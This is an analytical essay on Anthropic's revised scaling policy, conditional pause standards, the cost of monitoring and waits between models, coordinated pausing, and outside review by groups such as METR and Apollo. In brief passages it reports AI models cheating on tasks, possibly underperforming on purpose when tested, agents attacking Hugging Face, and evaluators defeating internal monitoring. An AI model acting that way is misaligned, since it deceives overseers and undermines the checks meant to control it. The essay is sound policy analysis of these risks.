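An appendix to version 3.0 still requires Anthropic to delay in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, though it may continue if it stops believing that it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can already make such an argument, and it must delay until its own protection is at least as good.

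Anthropic also promises that if a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard at a cost Anthropic could match, Anthropic will make a significant effort to do as well, though it will not necessarily delay anything.

The table compares these rules with the 2024 policy. It assumes that a model has reached the AI-research threshold and that Anthropic's safeguards fall short of what the company considers safe.

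| Situation | 2024 policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead. | Stop. | Delay while the lead lasts. |
| Every competitor at that level has strong safeguards. | Stop. | Delay until Anthropic's are as good. |
| A competitor at that level lacks equivalent safeguards and endangers the world. | Anthropic may lower its requirements if it admits the risk and argues for regulation. | No duty to delay |
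| Anthropic cannot tell which of these applies. | Stop. | Use its best judgement. |

Anthropic will probably be uncertain about its competitors most of the time, because companies keep their unreleased models and their security secret. It expects that it will often lack the information it needs. Under the old policy, this uncertainty required Anthropic to stop because it could not show that the exception applied, whereas version 3.0 usually lets it continue because it cannot show that the duty applies. The duty to match careful competitors also no longer applies if even one competitor is careless.

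### Later versions

Anthropic has revised the policy four times since then without restoring the promise. Version 3.1, of April 2026, clarified that the company remains free to pause development whenever it thinks it should, even if the policy does not require it. Anthropic said this had already been true under version 3.0. The change added no obligation to pause.

Anthropic announced no change to the rules on stopping in the next two versions. Version 3.2 strengthened the Trust's role in outside review, and version 3.3 revised the threshold for novel weapons. In version 3.4, released in July 2026, Anthropic kept the appendix on competitors.

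By autumn, Anthropic was looking for rules that would bind its competitors too. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic promised a policy framework on the speed of AI development in its October roadmap. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) then proposed legislation that would include limits on how fast AI systems could improve their successors. He still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

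That is a statement of intention with a very demanding condition. A company could believe that safe AI is possible in principle and still be unable to show that its next model is safe. ARC Evals' version of the rule required the company to stop in that case.

### Anthropic's case for the change

Anthropic mainly argues that a single company cannot control the total risk. If it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protection would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the field. The company acknowledged in February that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Mowshowitz quotes Jared Kaplan telling *Time* that stopping would not help anyone if competitors were "blazing ahead".

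How much a company would lose by pausing alone depends on how long it pauses and how far ahead it is. The argument also relies on the assumption that a company needs to be at the front to have influence. Amodei concedes in a footnote that Anthropic can still encourage others to adopt good practices from behind, though less powerfully. Williams and Freund add a benefit the argument omits, which is that accepting the losses from a pause would be credible evidence that the company took the danger seriously, and might persuade others to act.

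OpenAI's later experience gives each side some support. It paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, and its leaders afterwards cited the competitive disadvantage of acting alone as a reason for industry-wide limits, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The disadvantage was serious enough for the company to complain about, but the pause also gave its leaders a concrete reason to ask for common rules, which is roughly the effect Williams and Freund hoped for.

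Another argument is that Anthropic might be unable to reach the later levels without help from governments. It found ASL-3 feasible at a reasonable cost, but it cites RAND's judgement that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic considered defining the higher levels so that it could easily comply, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

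This argument would hold even if Anthropic were the only AI company in the world, because a requirement that nobody can meet would stop it indefinitely. Whether that is a flaw depends on how great the danger is. ARC Evals accepted in 2023 that some capabilities might call for an indefinite pause, so an unattainable safeguard may be a reason to wait until governments can help.

Karnofsky, who had advised ARC Evals in 2023, led the work on version 3.0 at Anthropic. In his own post about the change, he argued that a company cannot choose good binding commitments years in advance, because it knows too little about future models and may commit to the wrong thing. He also thought sufficient regulation unlikely. He wrote that the situation might be different if there were strong and broad political support for treating AI like nuclear power.

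Mowshowitz understands Karnofsky to think that Anthropic should not slow down merely because it cannot prevent theft of its weights, even at the AI-research threshold. This differs greatly from the original example of a conditional standard, ARC Evals' 2023 proposal, in which inadequate security was the clearest reason for halting training. Anthropic has since acted more cautiously than the view Mowshowitz attributes to Karnofsky suggests. In November it postponed pretraining its next model by six weeks, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that it is using some of the time to set up computing systems that protect weights better.

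### The temptation not to declare a threshold

Williams and Freund also report the argument that a severe penalty for reaching a threshold gives a company a reason to deny having reached it. Suppose the evidence about a new model is evenly balanced. If crossing the threshold means writing a report, managers can readily assume the model has crossed it. If it means halting all training for a year, they have a strong reason to find fault with the tests, and staff may hesitate to present worrying results.

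Anthropic's record fits this account. It applied the ASL-3 safeguards while the biological evidence was still unclear. After deciding that Claude Opus 4.6 did not reach the researcher threshold, it still wrote a report on the risk of sabotage, as it had promised with the previous model. Both precautions let the company keep training, but no company is likely to pause its own training whenever a test is unclear.

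A company could also reduce the temptation by keeping the stop and letting someone else decide whether a model has reached the threshold, so the argument does not show that it should remove the stop. Under version 3.0, Anthropic still has some reason to avoid declaring a model highly capable, since such a model can trigger outside review and, if Anthropic is clearly ahead, a delay.

The argument is also harder to reconcile with the claim that the old promise was always conditional. If Anthropic could easily have used its 2024 exception, crossing a threshold would have harmed it less, and the temptation would have been weaker. Both claims can hold only if using the exception would also have harmed the company. That is plausible, because Anthropic would have had to admit publicly that the overall risk was serious when many people believed it had promised to stop.

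### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Mowshowitz says many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments, and he agrees. He still welcomed its decision to announce the change before it had to choose between pausing and breaking the rule. But he objects that people had relied on the promise, and that withdrawing it makes later commitments, by Anthropic or anyone else, harder to trust.

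In an online discussion that Mowshowitz quotes, a critic complained that Anthropic's first policy did not make clear when the company would pause. Evan Hubinger, who worked at Anthropic, answered that the conditions were "very clear" and that his critic could not have read the document. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Some said they were ready to pause if they could not protect its model weights from state-backed hackers.

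Hubinger has since defended his comment by saying it described where the lines were, not whether they would ever move. Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, also thinks people have taken it out of context. But he writes that much of the first policy's text, and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024, made the commitments sound far more ironclad than version 3.0 does. He thinks this showed poor judgement, including his own. He still considers version 3.0 a substantial improvement, because he thinks precise thresholds written years in advance lead companies to work on the wrong things.

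Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, argued that Anthropic had benefited from the stronger impression by using it to answer critics, recruit people who cared about safety and make the case for voluntary rules while governments were considering stricter ones. Thomas partly accepted the point about recruitment but disputed the one about voluntary rules, saying companies had tried them so that governments could later turn the successful ones into law. He also said staff had discussed a policy like version 3.0 as early as January 2025, more than a year before the public learned of it.

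Williams and Freund also began with a negative view, mainly because dropping the promise made it more likely that Anthropic would deploy models with unacceptable risks. They became more positive as they studied the policy. In their view, Anthropic had three options:

- keep the promise and actually pause, which would mean falling behind;
- keep the promise and use the exception when the time came, which would tempt the company to argue that it was adding little risk even when it was adding a lot;
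- drop the promise, explain why and offer something else.

They preferred the last. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they noted that the exception had made every commitment conditional in principle. They valued the Risk Reports, particularly for internal models, but wanted more binding promises that would not burden Anthropic much, such as minimum staffing for the roadmap's goals and board approval before it deploys models above a certain level. They also said that a company that blames a lack of collective action should campaign harder for regulation.

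The exception weakens the charge that Anthropic violated the text of its policy. After October 2024, a careful reader could see that the policy might release Anthropic from its requirements if a competitor was careless. Anthropic had also always kept the power to amend the policy, and it did so before the rule forced it to stop. This defence is weaker for the 2023 version, whose exception covered only an extreme emergency. Anyone who joined or supported Anthropic in that first year had good reason to think it would stop even if an ordinary competitor did not.

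The exception does not explain the whole change either. It covered only cases in which a competitor had reached a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic has now also dropped its duty to stop in cases where it does not know what its competitors are doing. The collective action problem justifies an exception for careless competitors, but Anthropic also has to argue that some safeguards are unattainable, or that a firm rule distorts its judgement, to justify this further step. Both arguments have some merit, and neither depends on what anyone believed in 2023.

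The complaint about lost trust depends on having taken the policy as a promise, and a person who always regarded it as a statement of good intentions has lost little. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he wants the company held responsible for having made the promise. These positions are consistent, since it can be right to abandon a bad promise and still wrong to have let people rely on it. He now objects when Anthropic's staff say the company is "committed" to its Risk Reports, and would prefer that they say "intending".

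Chris Painter of METR worried that without a clear threshold, danger could increase gradually and never set off an alarm. Williams and Freund feared that other companies would copy the weaker promise but not the new reports. If they did, Anthropic would have more reason to worry about careless competitors, partly because of its own decision.

In April 2026, Mowshowitz offered to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at a significant cost to itself. The six-week delay in November had a cost, but Amodei described it as a proactive step, not a response to a particular danger. The delay is evidence that Anthropic will sometimes slow down by choice, but it doesn't show whether the company would obey a rule that required it to stop when its leaders wanted to continue.

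## How such a standard would slow development

A developer that follows a conditional standard can lose time in several ways. It may have to stop training because a model reaches a threshold before the safeguards are ready. It also uses computing power for monitoring and moves staff from making models more capable to making them safer. Some proposals would also make it wait a fixed time before using a new model to help build the next one. How much this delays the frontier, the highest level of capability that any developer has reached, depends on what other developers do in the meantime.

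### A stop while safeguards catch up

Suppose a developer's newest model reaches a threshold on 1 January, but its safeguards won't be ready until 1 April. The developer starts no larger training run for three months, but it keeps doing research on smaller models. What it learns speeds up the next large run enough to recover a third of the lost time, so the net delay is 3 × (1 − 1/3) = 2 months. OpenAI likewise continued smaller runs during its slowdown in August 2026.

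Now suppose a rival is six weeks behind and does not stop. The developer finishes on 1 August a model that it would otherwise have finished on 1 June. The rival finishes an equally capable model in mid-July. The world gets AI at that level six weeks late, although the developer lost two months. The general rule is:

delay of the frontier = the smaller of the developer's delay and the rival's lag

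The closest rival that keeps going limits how much a stop can delay the frontier. If the stop had set the developer back only one month, the developer would still have finished first, and the frontier would have arrived one month later.

In the example, the developer also goes from six weeks ahead of its rival to about two weeks behind. If the rival has weaker safeguards, the first model at the new level comes from the company less able to control it. When METR proposed responsible scaling policies in 2023, it acknowledged that they could increase risk in this way.

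If the leading country stops, a rival can take longer to catch up than the current gap between them. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* puts the American lead over China at about four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. China would slow down because much of its progress comes from algorithms discovered in America and from distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

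The table uses that estimate to compare a stop that delays each participating developer by 2 months with one that delays each by 18 months.

| Who stops | Closest developer that continues | Frontier delay from a 2-month loss | Frontier delay from an 18-month loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leader alone | An American rival 6 weeks behind | 6 weeks | 6 weeks |
| All American developers | Chinese developers, about 12 months from catching up | 2 months | 12 months |
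| Developers everywhere | None | 2 months | 18 months |

On these assumptions, American companies could get the full benefit of a short stop without any agreement with China. A worldwide agreement adds delay only if the stop sets them back by more than a year.

The length of a conditional stop depends on how late the safeguards are. A developer loses no time if its safeguards are ready when needed, but loses two years if they are three years late and it again makes up a third of the delay. Nobody can therefore say in advance how much a conditional standard would slow AI development, and its supporters can disagree widely about this.

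Holding back a release may not delay frontier development at all, because a company can still use the unreleased model internally to help build the next one. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei's estimate that Anthropic gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back its Mythos model from February to June, but that was a commercial sacrifice.

### The running cost of monitoring

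Monitoring takes compute even if the developer never has to stop training. OpenAI estimated in August that its new monitoring system adds roughly 20 per cent to the compute used for the inference it covers. Inference means running a trained model, which is also part of reinforcement learning.

The system checks every token with detectors that inspect the model's internal activity. The detectors pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more computing power as the concern becomes more serious. OpenAI requires this monitoring for all RL training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools, and whenever Astra uses tools.

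Monitoring uses less than 20 per cent of OpenAI's total compute, because OpenAI does not monitor everything. If a company has 100 units of compute and uses 40 for monitored inference, a 20 per cent overhead takes another 8 units from its other work. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that OpenAI did not disclose what share of its compute it monitors, so outsiders cannot calculate the total overhead. OpenAI said it would not pass the cost on to customers.

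A constant overhead delays a growing company without permanently slowing it. Suppose a company's compute grows threefold a year, and monitoring makes it use 1.2 times as much compute for the same work. It then reaches each level of output 12 × log 1.2 ÷ log 3 ≈ 2 months later than it would have without monitoring. If it needs 1.08 times as much compute, the delay is about 0.8 months. In either case, the delay does not grow over time.

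The actual delay could be longer. A company with less compute for experiments may discover better algorithms more slowly, which would make the delay grow. Stronger models may also need more expensive monitors. False alarms take time too, since OpenAI expects its teams to pause an activity if they cannot clear a highest-priority alert within 30 minutes. If ten such alerts a month each stopped a training run for six hours, the run would lose 60 of about 720 hours, or 8 per cent.

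Security work also slows development. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI required stronger isolation for work that runs code written by models. It reported that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold in mid-August while engineers moved them to safer systems. A company does much of this work once, but it may have to repeat it when a model becomes good enough to defeat the new protections.

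### Moving staff to safety work

Companies can also slow capability research by moving researchers to other work. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar a la IA de frontera* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and plans to add more than 100 others, including leaders of its capability research. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI shifted resources towards safety during its August slowdown.

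Moving staff from capabilities to safeguards early can prevent a longer delay later. Suppose a company has 1,000 people working on capabilities and 200 on safeguards. It will reach a threshold in six months, but the safeguards required at that threshold will take nine. If it moves 100 people to safeguards, that team grows by half and can finish in six months, provided that the work divides evenly. The capability team shrinks by a tenth, so its six months of work takes at most about 6.7 months. The company loses up to three weeks instead of the three months it would have lost by stopping.

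A conditional standard gives managers a reason to assign more people to safety work, but that work can rarely be divided evenly among them. New staff need time to learn it, and more people may not find a missing scientific idea any sooner.

Governments could require this kind of shift. The AI Futures Project suggests that each frontier developer might have to use at least 70 per cent of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 per cent for safety research, which would leave at most 5 per cent for improving capabilities. The project credits Evan Hubinger with inspiring the safety minimum.

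The AI Futures Project would make companies publish the results and most of the code from the safety share, to stop them from labelling capability research as safety research. A company that used the share for capabilities would pay the full cost of the research and share the benefit with its competitors. But a company might keep its best methods out of its safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the experiments less relevant to its real models. The project would therefore start with a minimum safety share of about 5 per cent and raise it if the arrangement worked.

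### A fixed wait between models

A fixed wait slows development more when companies build models quickly. Adding two months to a 12-month cycle makes it 14 months, which cuts the pace by about 14 per cent (2 ÷ 14). If AI has shortened the cycle to one month, the same wait makes it three months and cuts the pace by about 67 per cent.

| Normal time between models | Cut from a 14-day wait | Cut from a 60-day wait | Cut from a 90-day wait |
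|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 4% | 14% | 20% |
| 6 months | 7% | 25% | 33% |
| 3 months | 13% | 40% | 50% |
| 1 month | 32% | 67% | 75% |

On 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a much more capable new model to advance its next frontier models. The developer could use the model for safety work during the wait, which a qualified government agency could extend. Amodei wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without people taking part. This might produce new models very quickly, and the table shows that a wait would slow it far more than it would slow today's development.

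Anthropic is trying a shorter version, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to make future models more capable. Amodei says the company may lengthen the wait, and that even a limited delay prevents a new model from being used immediately to develop the next generation. On a yearly cycle, a 14-day wait can slow development by only about 4 per cent, so the trial mainly tests whether a company can work under such a rule.

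The table gives the largest possible effect, because it assumes no work on the next model happens during the wait. In practice, researchers can keep working with older models. If an older model lets them work at 80 per cent of the speed they would reach with the new one, they lose 12 days during a 60-day wait, or about 3 per cent of a yearly cycle. If the new model is so much better that the old one gives only 20 per cent of the speed, they lose 48 days, which still cuts the pace of a 30-day cycle by 62 per cent.

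People who doubt that AI will soon improve itself rapidly have little reason to oppose a wait, since they should expect it to slow development only slightly. The AI Futures Project makes the same argument for a stricter rule, under which companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. The public would probably get each model before that model helped build its successors. The rule would also delay the point at which a misaligned model could sabotage research or shape the next model to share its goals.

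The exemption for safety work lets safety researchers use the best model for a period when capability researchers cannot. The company must then enforce the distinction between the two kinds of work, even though a better training method may make a model both safer and more capable. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides for itself which kind it is doing. The AI Futures Project would like exemptions for safety research, testing and monitoring, but would drop them if they proved too easy for companies to abuse.

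A fixed wait applies whether or not a company's safeguards work, so it can delay a company that is ready and let another proceed before its safeguards are. The Next Web reports that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, has argued for giving companies enough time to meet a safety standard instead of imposing a fixed delay. A fixed period is easier to enforce, however, because an inspector needs only a date and a record of how the company used the model. The two rules could also be combined by setting a minimum wait and extending it if the company has not yet met the safety condition.

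Economic theory offers some support for limiting speed. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) studied how to regulate a technology when people learn about its effects both by expanding it and by letting time pass. They found that an adaptive cap on how much the technology can grow per unit of time gives the best worst-case guarantee, whichever way the learning works. It is also the only rule with that guarantee that the regulator would not later want to abandon. A wait between models is a looser limit than this cap because it does not restrict how much each model improves, so a company could build fewer models with bigger gains.

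### Conditional standards and an immediate pause

Supporters of an immediate pause object that a conditional standard lets companies keep racing until somebody shows that a model is dangerous. Hubinger replied in *RSPs are pauses done right* that anyone who wants a pause must have some idea of what would end it, and should campaign to write that condition into RSPs. Someone who wants a permanent stop could ask for a condition that nobody can meet. He also thought companies and governments would give up possible future gains more readily than present ones, so they would accept strict rules for models that did not yet exist.

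The first two commenters on his post disagreed. One objected to the vague commitments, the immature tests and the lack of any answer to a competitor who ignored the rules. This commenter also thought that the chance of a moratorium depended partly on what influential groups said about it, and that Anthropic and ARC Evals therefore made stronger measures less likely each time they called them unrealistic.

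The other commenter thought that even a full set of working tests would not be enough, because people can test only for the dangers they have imagined. In this commenter's view, a developer should also need strong evidence that there were no other dangers, and should pause without it. Hubinger accepted that unknown dangers were a problem. He hoped to catch them by understanding how a model works internally, and he expected companies to stop at the highest thresholds until researchers could do this. The two therefore disagreed mostly about when to stop, since Hubinger would let companies continue until they neared those thresholds.

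The accuracy of the tests is therefore crucial. Hubinger thought developers could measure capabilities reliably with fine-tuning and careful engineering. He also expected dangerous abilities to develop together, so a test of one would give some warning of the others. That expectation is less reassuring now that models often suspect they are being tested, because a model could deliberately underperform on every test at once. A standard can still work with uncertain tests if it requires developers to stop training whenever they cannot rule out danger, but companies have strong reasons to avoid that rule.

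Christiano and Karnofsky supported conditional standards more reluctantly, largely because a worldwide pause seemed politically difficult. Their argument depends on probabilities that nobody knows. Suppose a campaign for a pause has a 10 per cent chance of success, while a conditional standard has a 50 per cent chance of adoption and would catch 80 per cent of dangerous models. The standard then has a 40 per cent chance of stopping a given dangerous model, compared with 10 per cent for the pause campaign. If the standard's tests caught only 10 per cent of such models, its chance would fall to 5 per cent, and the pause campaign would be the better choice. People can support both, unless promoting the standard makes a pause less likely, as the first commenter feared.

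Events since 2023 partly support the critics. The second commenter warned that companies might reinterpret their conditions at the critical moment and continue. Anthropic withdrew its general promise to stop in February 2026, as its models were approaching important thresholds. The same commenter had also suggested that companies publish separate rules for acting alone and for acting under an international agreement. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy makes a similar distinction, but the commenter had wanted it used to demand stricter measures, and Anthropic introduced it while relaxing its own.

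Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defended vague early commitments as first versions that companies could try and improve. He argued that rigorous risk management might take decades to develop, so critics should pay more attention to how often companies revise their policies and whether they resolve the open questions. This is a good reason to publish an imperfect policy but a weaker reason to continue training under one, because a supporter of a pause could accept that the science will take decades and conclude that training should wait for it.

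Many people now argue for "pacing" the frontier, which can mean less than a pause. *The Pacing of the Frontier* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, comparing a pause to braking a car and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 to 10,000 miles per hour. Amodei supports pacing but rejects a pause. In a reply to Amodei's November essay, Mowshowitz asked him to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if it included all relevant parties. Amodei's worry about authoritarian states would not apply to such a pause, so his only remaining reasons to reject it would be his beliefs that AI has great benefits and that companies can build it safely.

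Some opponents would reject even a pause that every country joined. *AI pause will likely backfire* argues that the worldwide institutions needed to enforce such a pause would create too great a risk of permanent global tyranny. The objection also applies to a worldwide conditional standard, because enforcing it would require checking that no developer anywhere trained past the limit. It applies much less to a national rule, which existing regulators and courts could enforce.

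People who agree that AI development should slow down at some point disagree about when. A month of delay may be worth more later, when safety researchers can study more capable models and use them in their work. People may also be more willing to agree to a pause once they have clearer evidence of danger. But the AI Futures Project warns that a government planning to act later might change its mind, or take so long to agree it was time to act that models would pass more dangerous capability levels first. Its members disagree about whether aggressive slowing would be good yet, but they all support a moderate trial now so that governments and companies can learn how to slow development.

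### Getting several developers to stop together

A company that stops alone may lose its lead and barely slow frontier development. Joe Benton, who left an Anthropic safety team in September 2026, wrote that his former colleagues feel their companies must either stop and let less conscientious ones take their place, or continue and risk helping to cause enormous harm (quoted in Știrile ProTV, *Încă un semnal de alarmă în privința Inteligenței Artificiale*).

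Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a way out in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model failed, its developer would pause certain research and development, and the other developers would learn of the result and pause related work. They would study the danger, prepare safeguards and resume only after meeting agreed safety thresholds. Alaga and Schuett described four versions:

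- Each company pauses voluntarily, under pressure from the public.
- Companies agree among themselves to pause under stated conditions.
- One auditor tests every company's models, and all the companies pause if any model fails.
- The law requires developers to test their models and to pause if they find dangerous capabilities.

Under this scheme, a company stops even if its own model is not yet dangerous, which protects the leader's position. Pachocki's proposed limits on pretraining loss would instead let a company that was behind continue until it reached the same limit. If the leader were six weeks ahead and waited two months at the limit, its rival could catch up before the wait ended. Leaders therefore have reason to prefer coordinated pausing, while companies further behind may object to stopping because of a danger in someone else's model.

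Competition law is a serious obstacle to a private agreement. The Sherman Act, the main US competition law, bans agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Competitors may often agree on technical safety standards, but a promise to hold back their best products looks more like an agreement to limit supply. A safety motive may not make such a promise legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that they could refuse to bid against each other on price because competition would lead to unsafe work, and said the argument should be addressed to Congress.

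Companies have some ways around the problem. Each can adopt its own policy without making an agreement, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done, but then it cannot count on the others to do the same. A government could order the stop, so the companies would be obeying a rule instead of making a deal. A third option, which Amodei asked for in September according to Știrile ProTV, is for the American government to grant exemptions that let AI companies coordinate on safety standards. An American exemption would not protect them in the European Union, which has its own ban on agreements that restrict competition.

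An antitrust exemption would have to be narrow. If a few large companies could lawfully agree on when to train, they might use that power to keep out a newcomer or to delay products that would lower prices. A regulator could reduce this danger by approving each pause in training and the evidence required to end it, but it would then need much of the expertise required to order pauses itself.

Companies also need a way to check that the others have stopped. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for its next model, and nobody outside will see the day pretraining starts. It had earlier criticised an Anthropic pledge to slow down if every rival did the same, arguing that one of them never would. Even a sincere pledge of that kind has no effect if the companies cannot verify each other's behaviour.

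Some rules are much easier to verify than others. The AI Futures Project thinks that a complete pause on improving capabilities would be relatively simple to enforce, for example by requiring companies to use all their running computers to serve outside customers. Auditors with broad internal access could check this, with help from whistleblowers. A limit on AI's role in research is harder to verify, because an auditor must judge whether what a model did counted as AI research.

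Verification between countries would need further safeguards, because a government can tamper with equipment in ways that a company probably would not. The AI Futures Project suggests putting monitoring devices on data-centre networks, and worries about "dark compute", meaning computing power that an agreement fails to cover. A hidden data centre matters more in a long stop than in a short one, because its owner has more time to overtake the countries that complied.

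Support for international coordination has grown inside AI companies. Pachocki called for it in September in *An Alien Mind* (2026). *Should we pace AI self improvement* (Fist and Khan, 2026) reports that more than 1,300 employees of American frontier developers signed an open letter asking their government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic both posted messages in support. Amodei has welcomed a hotline between Washington and Beijing for reporting AI incidents, though a hotline does not oblige either government to stop anything.

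The AI Futures Project argues that the United States could usefully slow down without such an agreement. China might follow, and if it did not, American companies could speed up again before they lost their lead. Slowing down could even extend the lead if companies used the time to improve security, because otherwise China could steal a powerful model soon after an American company trained it. The argument is plausible, but somebody would have to notice in time that China was catching up, and China's best models may also be secret.

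### What happens when a stop ends

Developers can accumulate chips and ideas during a stop and then use them all at once. In Anthropic's example of an ordinary year, compute and algorithms each improve threefold. Suppose a rule stops large training runs for a year, but companies keep buying chips at the old rate and algorithmic research continues at half speed. Compute still grows threefold, and algorithms improve by a factor of √3. When the rule ends, a developer can begin a run with 3 × √3 ≈ 5.2 times the effective compute of its last one.

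Without the stop, the factor would have been 3 × 3 = 9, so the developer is behind by a factor of about 1.7. At the ordinary rate of progress, it needs only three more months to reach that level. The year-long stop therefore causes a lasting delay of three months, and when it ends, the developer makes nine months of ordinary progress in a single jump.

For most of that year, the stop still kept models less capable than they would otherwise have been, and it gave safety researchers more time to prepare for the next ones. But if the researchers did not use the time well, a sudden jump could be more dangerous than the gradual progress it replaced, because developers would have less chance to notice new problems while they were small.

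The longer a stop lasts, the more excess compute builds up, which the AI Futures Project calls "dry tinder". It worries about this mainly for international agreements, which could last years or decades and might then collapse. It considers the problem less important for a national slowdown, which would probably last a year at most. In its plan for an international agreement, it proposes that countries be able to destroy each other's computing capacity, so that nobody would gain by breaking the agreement first.

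Rules on compute and research could reduce the jump when training resumes, but neither would eliminate it. If companies had to use their chips to serve customers, they could not train with them during the stop, but they could return to training when it ended, using data they had prepared in advance. A limit on algorithmic research would prevent some of the backlog, but researchers would keep having ideas.

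A conditional standard can also control how companies resume training. It could limit the first run after a stop to, say, twice the effective compute of the last one, and require new tests and a review of the safeguards before the next doubling. A developer with 5.2 times its former effective compute would reach its new maximum in three steps. These steps would delay the developer further, while a competitor outside the standard could make the full increase in one run.

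## Outside review and the law

A company that writes its own conditional standard chooses the threshold, runs the tests and decides whether its model has crossed it. The managers who decide also stand to lose from a stop, which tempts even honest ones to doubt an unwelcome result. Much can therefore depend on who judges. On Anthropic's AI-research threshold, the public would have had only the company's answer if METR had not made its own estimate of the company's acceleration.

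Outsiders can check a company's judgement in several ways, listed here from weakest to strongest.

| Check | What outsiders can do | Who can stop the training |
|---|---|---|
| Published report | Read what the company chose to disclose | The company |
| Review of a report | Compare the company's argument with some of the evidence behind it | The company |
| Embedded evaluators | Examine models and records inside the company, and run their own tests | The company |
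| Audit | Judge whether the company met a stated requirement | The company, unless a law or contract says what follows from a failed audit |
| Licence or veto | Refuse permission | The regulator |

Only a licence requirement or an outside veto takes the decision to continue training away from the company. The other checks make a bad decision easier to notice and harder to defend, but this helps only if customers, investors, employees or governments react.

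### Reports and outside reviews of them

Mowshowitz finds that reports by Anthropic, OpenAI and sometimes Google on their own risks often reveal things that embarrass the company or alarm the reader. But he does not see how a law could define such reports precisely enough to stop an unwilling company from complying with an uninformative one. Readers also cannot tell what a company has left out.

A reviewer can, if the company shows it more than the public sees. METR's *Updates* lists four reviews of Anthropic's risk reports in 2026:

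- 12 March: the report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6
- 8 May: the section on automated research in the February Risk Report
- 20 October: the section on misalignment in high-stakes settings in the August Risk Report
- 5 November: the section on automated research in the August Risk Report

METR had an unredacted version for the November review and questioned Anthropic's conclusion that the company had not reached the AI-research threshold. The disagreement is useful because Anthropic's stricter requirements depend on that judgement.

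However, both reviews of the sections on automated research appeared at least nine weeks after the reports. Anthropic published the system card for Mythos 5.2 four days after the November review, which covered models from July. A review this late can improve the next report, but it can hardly affect a decision about the model it examines.

A reviewer may also need the company's permission to publish. In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, using a version without safety restrictions and with access to the model's raw written reasoning. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published summary. METR still reported that it had caught the model cheating on its tasks more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same software. But readers cannot know whether METR would have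 written more if it had not needed approval.

Evaluators who can attack a system themselves may find flaws that its designers might not know about and would therefore omit from an otherwise accurate report. In the spring, a METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. In the autumn, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, did the same at OpenAI and also found new ones.

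### Embedded evaluators at OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators access like an employee's, and Altman pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same. Ten days later, OpenAI published four areas it wanted outside assessors to test and seven principles for their work. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles give the company time to fix a problem before the assessor publishes it. This delay is normal for security flaws, since early publication would help attackers, but it is harder to justify for a finding that a company should not have started a training run.

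OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations.

| Assessor | What it examines | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Two reports, with possible redactions |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run | Its findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
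| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A report on released models only |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to monitor and debug training | Findings as the work proceeds, though OpenAI's researchers are its main audience |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work inside OpenAI for four months. Under the pilot's publication rules, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if that information supports a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

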